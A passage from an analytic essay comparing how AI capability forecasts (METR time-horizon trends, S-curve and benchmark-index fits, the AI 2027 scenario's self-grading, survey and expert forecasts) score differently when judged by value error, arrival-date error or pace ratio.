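| Doubling every 212 days | −2.0; 14 months late | −1.6; 10 months late |
| Doubling every 120 days | −0.7; 3 months late | −0.1; less than a month late |
| Doubling every 104 days | −0.3; 1 month late | +0.4; 1 month early |

The change of tasks could therefore account for about four of the slow line's 14 months. It would also reverse the order of the two fast lines, but the slow line comes last either way.

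Accounting for measurement error does not change the conclusion. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and both fast lines fall inside it. The slow line's 183 minutes falls below it, as does the 240 minutes given by a doubling time of 171 days, the fast end of METR's own interval for the doubling time. Even if the true value were 5 hours, the slow line would be 0.7 doublings too low and five months late.

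By 8 May 2026, METR had listed a system with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The slow line gave about 4 hours for that date, which was at least two doublings too low. The 104-day line gave 18 hours, which may have been too high or too low, because the measurement is only a lower bound.

The short trend, which METR trusted least, gave the better forecast for this year. METR had preferred the longer trend because the short one depended on few systems and changed with the choice of data, which are good reasons in general. It also suggested that growth might have sped up since 2024 because developers had begun training systems to carry out long sequences of actions. This training could either keep raising the growth rate or give a one-time boost. METR thought a higher rate more likely, and the following year's results fitted that judgement better than the long-run trend. One year of one measure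 can't establish that short trends usually forecast better. If the boost had ended in March 2025, the long-run trend would probably have forecast better.

### Four earlier forecast origins

METR's time horizons for systems released in 2023 and 2024 allow a small rolling-origin backtest. At each origin, the test calculates the average slope from GPT-4's November 2023 version, which had a horizon of 8.6 minutes, to the newest frontier system. It then extends that slope to 24 November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. All the horizons come from METR's original tasks.

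| Forecast origin | Horizon at the origin | Doubling time so far | Forecast for November 2025 (actual: 289 minutes) | Value error | Arrival-date error | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 18 minutes | 208 days | 104 minutes | −1.5 | 10 months late | 1.6 |
| October 2024 | 29 minutes | 199 days | 116 minutes | −1.3 | 9 months late | 1.7 |
| December 2024 | 39 minutes | 180 days | 153 minutes | −0.9 | 5 months late | 1.5 |
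| February 2025 | 59 minutes | 171 days | 179 minutes | −0.7 | 4 months late | 1.4 |

The value and date errors both shrink by more than half between the first and last origins, mostly because the later forecasts cover a shorter distance. The pace ratio, which allows for the length of the wait, falls only from 1.6 to 1.4, so the smaller errors are not good evidence that the method was learning the new trend quickly.

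The four forecasts share a target and a first data point, so together they provide little more evidence than a single observation that growth sped up. Three of them also lie inside METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which begins at 109 minutes. No one could have made the 2024 forecasts at the time, because METR had not yet published any horizons.

### Curves that agree about the past

The straight line is only one of the shapes that fit METR's data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis that used systems up to GPT-5.2, compared four shapes. Its statistical model gives each task a difficulty, which depends partly on how long the task takes people, and each AI system an ability, which follows a curve over time.

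One curve was a straight line in ability, which means exponential growth in the horizon. A second, quadratic curve accelerates. The third was a power law, which can accelerate or slow down, and it accelerated when fitted to the data. The fourth levels off. The four models had similar scores for predicting results left out of the fit, but they give very different dates for reaching horizons of one month and 125 years at 50% success.

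| Curve | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

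The straight line's doubling time is about 4.3 months. When the quadratic curve reaches a horizon of one month, the straight line is at about 33 hours, still ten months (about 2.3 doublings) short. Measurements that end in early 2026 do not show this gap. Forecasts with similar errors on past values can therefore give arrival dates that differ by ten months for the nearer milestone, by two and a half years for the further one, and without limit if growth levels off.

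These fits include data from well after March 2025, so their dates are new forecasts and can't be compared with METR's original lines as if both had used the same data.

In a comment on the reanalysis, a METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the whole period best. The analyst then refitted the curves to all of METR's data. They again fit about equally well, although none of the smooth curves fit well around a visible kink in mid-2024. The analyst warned that the published intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human times as exact.

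The same reanalysis offers a check on how a value gap converts into a date gap. It calculates the 80% horizon both for a task of typical difficulty for its length and for a randomly chosen task of that length. The second horizon is much shorter, because hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons are 21 minutes and 0.8 minutes, a gap of 4.7 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, the arrival dates should differ by 20 months. This matches the straight-line forecasts, which put the one-month milestone in February 2029 under the first definition and October 2030 under the second.

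On the quadratic curve, the two dates are only 11 months apart, because the curve is steeper by the time it reaches a one-month horizon. The size of the gap is disputed. A statistician who works with METR used a similar model and found 80% horizons for recent systems about twice as long as METR's, whereas the reanalysis found them roughly ten times shorter. He suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

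### A curve that levels off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Ge, Bastani and Bastani, fits an S-shaped curve to 15 frontier systems, the latest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 19 November 2025. METR had rejected such curves because growth showed no sign of slowing. The paper's curve is steepest on 6 June 2025, more than five months before the latest system.

The S-curve fitted by Ge and his co-authors had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors on the horizon itself, which the S-curve was fitted to minimise and which the longest horizons dominate. METR's line was fitted to minimise errors on the logarithm of the horizon, where GPT-2 counts as much as GPT-5. The S-curve also has an extra parameter. Its lower error is therefore weak evidence that it will predict future horizons better. Ge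 and his co-authors acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable, and they present their work as a demonstration that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a rigorous forecast.

Even so, later measurements can show what kind of error such a curve makes. An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point. If its value at that point, in June 2025, was near o3's 110 minutes, its ceiling was roughly 220 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last system in the data and reached 289 minutes. A ceiling that high would require the curve to have been at about 145 minutes in June.

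The S-curve's ceiling of 220 minutes is 1.7 doublings below Claude Opus 4.6's 719 minutes. METR's slow line was 2.0 doublings too low on the same date, so the S-curve had a slightly smaller value error, though it used eight months more data. The slow line reached 719 minutes 14 months late, while the S-curve implied that no system would ever reach it. A table of value errors alone would make the two forecasts look about equally wrong.

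The paper's second model accounts for this result better. It multiplies two S-curves, one for a system's basic ability and one for its ability to reason step by step before answering. When one technology levels off, a newer one can keep total growth close to exponential. In this model, basic ability grew fastest in November 2024 and reasoning ability grows fastest in June 2026, so fast growth in early 2026 is expected. Progress would slow afterwards unless developers found a third technology.

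### Combined benchmark scores

METR's tasks cover a narrow range of work, and most other tests last only a few years before AI systems reach the top score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 tests into one scale. Each model has a capability *C*, and each test has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, which is larger when its questions are closer together in difficulty. The expected score is

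score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The method uses no release dates, yet the capability of frontier models rose almost linearly over time. The rise was 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

To give these units a meaning, Ho and colleagues related them to METR's time horizons. They fitted the relation on a random sample of about 60% of the models that METR had also measured and checked it on the rest, where capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. This check shows how well one measure predicts the other for systems of the same period. It is not a backtest, because the sample used for the fit could include models released after those used for the check.

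Extending the trend by three years gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which Ho and colleagues convert to a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30. The ends of that interval match their formula only if a week has 168 hours. In 40-hour working weeks, they would be 11 and 125. Comparing this forecast with METR's working month without making the same conversion would introduce an error of two doublings, which is more than eight months on this trend.

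With that adjustment, the trend reaches METR's 167-hour month in about August 2027, two years before METR's central date. The trend can also be scored against one result, Claude Opus 4.6. Starting from GPT-5's capability in August 2025, the trend and the formula give a horizon of 498 minutes for 5 February 2026, which is half a doubling too low and about two months late. The error is smaller than the slow line's, but Ho and colleagues had another half-year of data and forecast only a few months ahead.

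Errors in forecasts of single test scores are harder to convert into timing errors. METR cites Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues' *Forecasting frontier language model agent capabilities* (2025) among studies that predict test scores from training compute and other measures. Such scores can't pass 100%, so a forecast that is five points too low means a much larger timing error near the top of the test than in the middle. Ho and colleagues assign the commonsense-reasoning test WinoGrande a slope of 1. At that slope, their trend takes 4.4 months to raise the frontier score from 50% to 55%, but 16 months to raise it from 90% to 95%.

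Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method with a different scale. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. That is about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

| Period | Points a year | Timing error from five points |
|---|---|---|
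| Before April 2024 | about 8 | 7.6 months |
| After April 2024 | about 15 | 4 months |

Converting a value error into an arrival-date error again requires the forecast's own rate. Suppose a forecaster in April 2024 had known the current score exactly and extrapolated from it at the old rate. A year later, the forecast would have been 7 points too low. Dividing those 7 points by the new rate gives a delay of less than six months, but the forecast would not have reached the actual score for another 11 months.

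## Public AI forecasts graded by value, date and pace

Backtests apply a fixed rule to data the tester already has. Published forecasts are a stricter test because forecasters make them before anyone knows the outcome, but most mix trend lines with judgement. Graders have scored them by value, date and pace, and readers have sometimes confused the three. The conversions below are original calculations unless a source is cited.

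### How the AI 2027 team graded itself

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI systems automate coding early in 2027 and far surpass the best humans at every cognitive task by the end of that year. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the team forecast computing power early and copied those numbers into the story. The dates relied more on judgement. They matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began in 2024, and moving everything to 2028 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The published timeline forecasts therefore mainly explain the team's reasoning.

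In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions up to the end of 2025 by their pace ratios. OpenAI's revenue is an example. The team expected annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of $18 billion at the end of 2025 and $55 billion for the leading company a year later. Actual revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion. A straight line on a log scale between the two forecasts reaches $20 billion about a month after the end of 2025. The forecast growth would therefore have taken about ten months, but it took nine, and dividing ten by nine gives a pace ratio of slightly over 1.1.

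AI Futures Project averaged the ratios within each category of prediction and then took the mean or median across categories. The results ranged from 58% to 66%, which the team summarised as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly as expected. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight averaged 53%. The team preferred to count computing power as one category because it is most uncertain about how capable a given amount of computing power makes an AI system.

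The choice of average affects the dates implied by the grade. The scenario was published 21 months before the start of 2027 and 33 months before the end of that year. At a pace of 65%, those intervals become 32 and 51 months, which gives late 2027 and mid-2029, the dates that AI Futures Project reports. At 75%, they would end in August 2027 and December 2028. The team also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly in future, which moved its dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

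A pace below 100% is weak evidence that the team's own expectations were too fast, because its members considered 2027 the most likely single year but had later median dates. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post that also grades the scenario, explains this difference by arguing that a scenario in which every step takes its most likely time will usually run too fast, since a step can take years longer than expected but can't take less than zero time.

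### Valuation, time horizon and research speed-up

In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out and $500 billion in October, so the forecast date was four months too early. The value error depends on when it is measured. In June, the forecast was 0.7 doublings too high. The scenario's next forecast is $1 trillion in April 2026, and a constant growth rate between the two forecasts gives about $660 billion for October, which is 0.4 doublings too high. Both value errors convert to four months, the June error at OpenAI's average growth rate from June to October and the October error at the scenario's growth rate.

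OpenAI is a private company, so its official valuation changes only when investors agree on a new price. In September a grader would have found the valuation unchanged from the scenario's starting level and calculated a pace of zero. In a comment at Second Thoughts, Lifland gives the pace from the February grading as 44%. A reader there put OpenAI at $852 billion in spring 2026, which implies a pace of about 80%, and Lifland called valuations "about on trend". The pace rose from zero to about 80% in well under a year because the official valuation changes in steps, so it is a poor measure of how steadily the company grew. Another comment reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $1 trillion on secondary markets, where existing shareholders sell their shares. A grader who accepts those prices would record the trillion-dollar milestone earlier than one who waits for a funding round.

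For METR's 80% time horizon, the result depends on which forecast curve the grader uses. Against the curve on the team's first published graph, which contained an error, the horizon grew at 0.66 times the forecast pace. Against a central curve from the same April 2025 model, it grew at 1.04 times the forecast pace. Over nine months, the first curve was therefore three months too early and the second less than half a month too late. If both curves were doubling every four months by then, their value errors were +0.8 and −0.1 doublings.

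Research uplift scored 17%, mainly because the team had lowered its starting estimate. The team wrote the scenario before METR published its study of early-2025 coding tools, in which developers took longer when they could use AI. The reader who took 17% for a ratio of values was mistaken, because the two measures can differ widely. Suppose uplift was forecast to rise from 1.2 to 1.5 but only reached 1.25. It would have made 17% of the expected gain, but its value would be 83% of the forecast value, or 50% counting only the part of uplift above 1. In his correction, Lifland wrote that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which taken literally would mean 83% of the predicted pace.

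| Prediction | Value error | Arrival-date error | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | −0.15 doublings | 1 month too late | about 1.1 |
| Valuation of $500 billion | +0.4 doublings | 4 months too early | 0.44 |
| 80% horizon, central curve | −0.1 doublings | under half a month too late | 1.04 |
| 80% horizon, first published graph | +0.8 doublings | 3 months too early | 0.66 |
| Research uplift | depends on the scale | about 8 months too early | 0.17 |

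The first horizon graph has a larger error than the valuation forecast in doublings but a smaller error in months, because the forecast horizon was doubling more than twice as fast as the forecast valuation.

### One coding forecast, four paces

The scenario also includes a forecast of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software issues. AI Futures Project counted Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% as the best actual score. That is a gain of 2.5 points from the starting level of 72%, or 19% of the 13-point gain forecast.

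*Checking in on AI-2027* is much more favorable to the forecast. It counts scores from systems that make several attempts in parallel and choose one, and on that basis Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% on 29 September. The post describes progress as about a month late and three points short, and its author later put the slowdown at about 25%. A commenter compared the forecast gain of 15 points in five months with the actual gain of 12 points in six, and called that 33% slower. Extrapolating from the most recent growth of 1.8 points in four months, the same commenter estimated that scores would take almost seven more months to reach 85%, which is more than 60% slower.

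These assessments differ in the starting score, the attempts counted and whether the grader assumes that recent growth will continue. Only the post's "three points short" can be checked against the forecast without assuming a growth rate, and even that requires deciding how to treat parallel attempts. Four or five months is also too short for a stable pace ratio. A result on 29 September gives a pace of about 0.75 if "August" means the middle of the month and about 0.83 if it means the end.

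On OSWorld, a test of computer use, the forecast was 65% by August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% on 29 September, and another system scored 70% on 3 October. The forecast would have been three points too high if graded by value in late September, and about a month too early if graded by date a few days later. The test had also changed in the meantime. On the revised version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 28% to 36%, while OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%, so no single correction makes the old forecast comparable with the new scores.

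### The later gradings

By August 2026 the grade had improved. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70% to 90% and used 75% for their calculations. The scenario's "Automated Coder" would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%, or in early 2028 at 60%. An Automated Coder is an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

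The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't measure how much progress sped up, because the team also changed what it graded. It removed the computing predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified. It also began estimating uplift separately for AI systems that companies had released and those they used internally.

The largest miss in the August grading was public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the opinion survey the team used. One of the authors wrote in the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they perhaps should have excluded it, since public attention doesn't affect how fast AI systems improve. A single zero greatly lowers an average of a few categories. If five categories averaged 90% and public attention scored zero, the average of all six would be 75%.

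The pace ratio had little influence on the team's forecasts, and Kokotajlo moved his date for the Automated Coder only one month earlier because of it. The team now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, assuming that the part of uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, or 4.2 doublings, which takes 21 months and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

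That date depends heavily on the current level of uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value. If uplift starts there, the part above 1 has to double 8.9 times, and the Automated Coder arrives almost two years later. Uplifts of 1.04 and 2 are less than one doubling apart on an ordinary log scale, but 4.6 doublings apart after subtracting 1. A value error for uplift is therefore hard to interpret unless the scorer states the scale.

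In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If METR was right, the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Nineteen months after the scenario's publication, that is a pace ratio of about 1.26, compared with 0.17 for research uplift in February. The two ratios come from different estimates of different quantities, so comparing them doesn't show how much progress sped up. METR also would not have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

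In the November update, all the forecasters now expected that an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance for 2027 below 50% and warned that small differences in acceleration can produce large differences in dates.

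### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest, a forecasting and education project, asked people to predict what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 forecasters, most of them early in their careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Because the forecasters predicted values for a fixed date, value error is the natural way to score their 2025 predictions.

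Working out dates requires an assumption about the path, so each forecast in the table is a straight line from the starting value to the median forecast for the end of the year (on a log scale for revenue and public concern). The last column compares 31 December with the date when that line reaches the actual value. The actual values may have been reached earlier in the year, so forecasts marked "too late" were late by at least the amount given, and those marked "too early" were early by at most that amount.

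| Question | Start | Median forecast | Actual | Value error | Arrival-date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 1 month too late |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7 points | 5 months too early |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points | 9 months too late |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −13 points | 4 months too late |
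| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −1 point | half a month too late |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −0.9 doublings | 6 months too late |
| Americans who call technology the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | +1.7 doublings | 9 months too early |

The OSWorld forecast missed by more points than the SWE-bench forecast, but by fewer months. Forecasters expected scores to rise over the year by 36 points on OSWorld and only 16 on SWE-bench, so each point of error on SWE-bench equals more time. The comparison in months depends on the starting score for SWE-bench, which the survey originally listed as 55%, before OpenAI announced o3's result. Starting from 55%, the SWE-bench forecast was less than three months too early, and the OSWorld forecast was further off in both points and months.

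The revenue forecast combined two errors of nearly equal size. The survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of that year was $6.4 billion, or 0.4 doublings higher. Forecasters also expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold from the figure they saw, but it grew about 4.8-fold from the corrected one, which added an error of half a doubling. Each error made the forecast about three months late. Many respondents who explained their answers had extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, so this was largely a trend forecast.

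The Cybench forecast involved more judgement. Some respondents argued that the tasks were hard, or that companies would avoid reporting strong hacking results, instead of extrapolating from earlier scores. On FrontierMath, forecasters overreacted to the jump in o3's result. Forecasts made before it were far too low, and those made afterwards were somewhat too high.

Respondents could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The ranges contained it 87% of the time for SWE-bench and 70% for Cybench, but only 58% for revenue.

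Scoring by date could change how forecasters rank. On SWE-bench, the median forecast of 88% was 7 points too high and five months too early. Anyone who predicted between about 74% and 78% was closer than the median in points but further off in months, because a line rising that slowly doesn't reach 80.9% until May 2026 or later. On revenue, most forecasters would stay in the same order, because the typical forecast was far too low and the higher of two low forecasts is closer in both value and date.

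The published comparison of groups scored forecasts by value only. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than people who expected them later, but Epoch AI found the difference well within chance (p = 0.39). Rescoring by date might change which group comes first, but the gap is so small that the change would not be meaningful.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

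Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the 2025 survey, published new forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence on 14 January 2026. At the time, the longest 50% time horizon that METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance of more than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

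This was a trend forecast with a small upward adjustment. She explained in a follow-up post on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours. She raised that to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Steady exponential growth from Claude Opus 4.5's release to Cotra's forecast of 24 hours would have meant a doubling every 174 days. At that pace, the horizon would have been 6.5 hours on the day Opus 4.6 came out, 0.9 doublings too low, and would not have reached 12 hours until July, five months too late. Within weeks, Cotra, who now worked at METR, concluded that her forecast was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

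The change from 24 to 100 hours is two doublings. On her January line, a 100-hour horizon would have arrived at the end of 2027, so the new forecast brought it forward by a year. The 24-hour milestone moved forward by only seven months, from the end of December to late May, if the new line runs straight from Claude Opus 4.6 to 100 hours. The shifts differ because the new line is steeper as well as higher.

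Cotra relied more on judgement for the new number, because METR's tasks could hardly measure such horizons. She looked at individual results. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and AI agents had completed some precisely specified projects, such as writing a compiler, that would take people weeks. She also doubted that horizons of several weeks mean much, because people can divide most long projects into shorter tasks. A colleague had suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. If AI systems can divide projects in the same way, the horizon in one person's hours could rise sharply without a matching rise in ability, and value errors would grow with it.

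Her other forecasts ranged from pure extrapolation to pure judgement. She predicted a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is the latest score of 154 plus a year's growth at the recent rate. She predicted that the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would rise from $30.5 billion to $110 billion. She called this roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6-fold, and a fivefold increase would have given about $150 billion. At the growth rate she forecast, revenue would take about three months to grow from $110 billion to $150 billion. She used judgement to give a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Her estimate was still about 10% after she quadrupled her horizon forecast.

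### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a recurring survey of experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) covers the LEAP wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier. In the earlier survey, in mid-2025, panelists judged how likely AI was to reach various levels of impact in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Nobody can fully score those forecasts before 2040.

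Respondents to a survey that stays open for three weeks may be forecasting from different dates. On 8 May, three days before this wave closed, METR recorded an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, so only the last respondents could have known that figure. A scorer who compares panels with trend lines should extend the line from the data available when each panelist answered.

Some milestones have a date but no natural value. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, in July 2025. A forecast of July 2030 would have been five years too late, but that error can't be converted into doublings, because the standard is either reached or not. A forecast of the number of problems solved could be scored by value. Cotra notes that none of the systems solved the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest.

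### Two forecasts that may swap places

Cotra's January forecast and the AI Futures Project's central AI 2027 curve for the end of 2026 could rank differently by value and by date. The curve reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. A curve from the team's newer model, also set to the scenario's speed, reaches about a year, roughly four doublings more. METR's 50% horizons have been about five times as long as its 80% horizons, so 120 hours at 80% corresponds to about 600 hours at 50%. Reaching the central curve from the 8 May measurement would take 5.3 doublings in under eight months, or one every 45 days.

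If the horizon instead doubles every four months after 8 May, the 80% horizon will be about 12 hours at the end of the year, and the 50% horizon will be about 60 hours. The table scores both forecasts against 60 hours and treats each as a straight line starting at Claude Opus 4.5.

| | Cotra, January 2026 | AI 2027 team's central curve |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 600 hours |
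| Value error if the actual horizon is 60 hours | −1.3 doublings | +3.3 doublings |
| Arrival-date error for 60 hours | 7.5 months too late | 6.3 months too early |

Cotra's forecast would score better on value, and the team's curve would score better on date. This would hold for any year-end horizon between about 54 and 120 hours. Sixty hours is close to the lower end of that range, so a measurement only 0.2 doublings lower would give Cotra the better score on both. The team's curve also accelerates, which a straight line ignores. It depicts a scenario faster than the team's medians, whereas 24 hours was Cotra's median.
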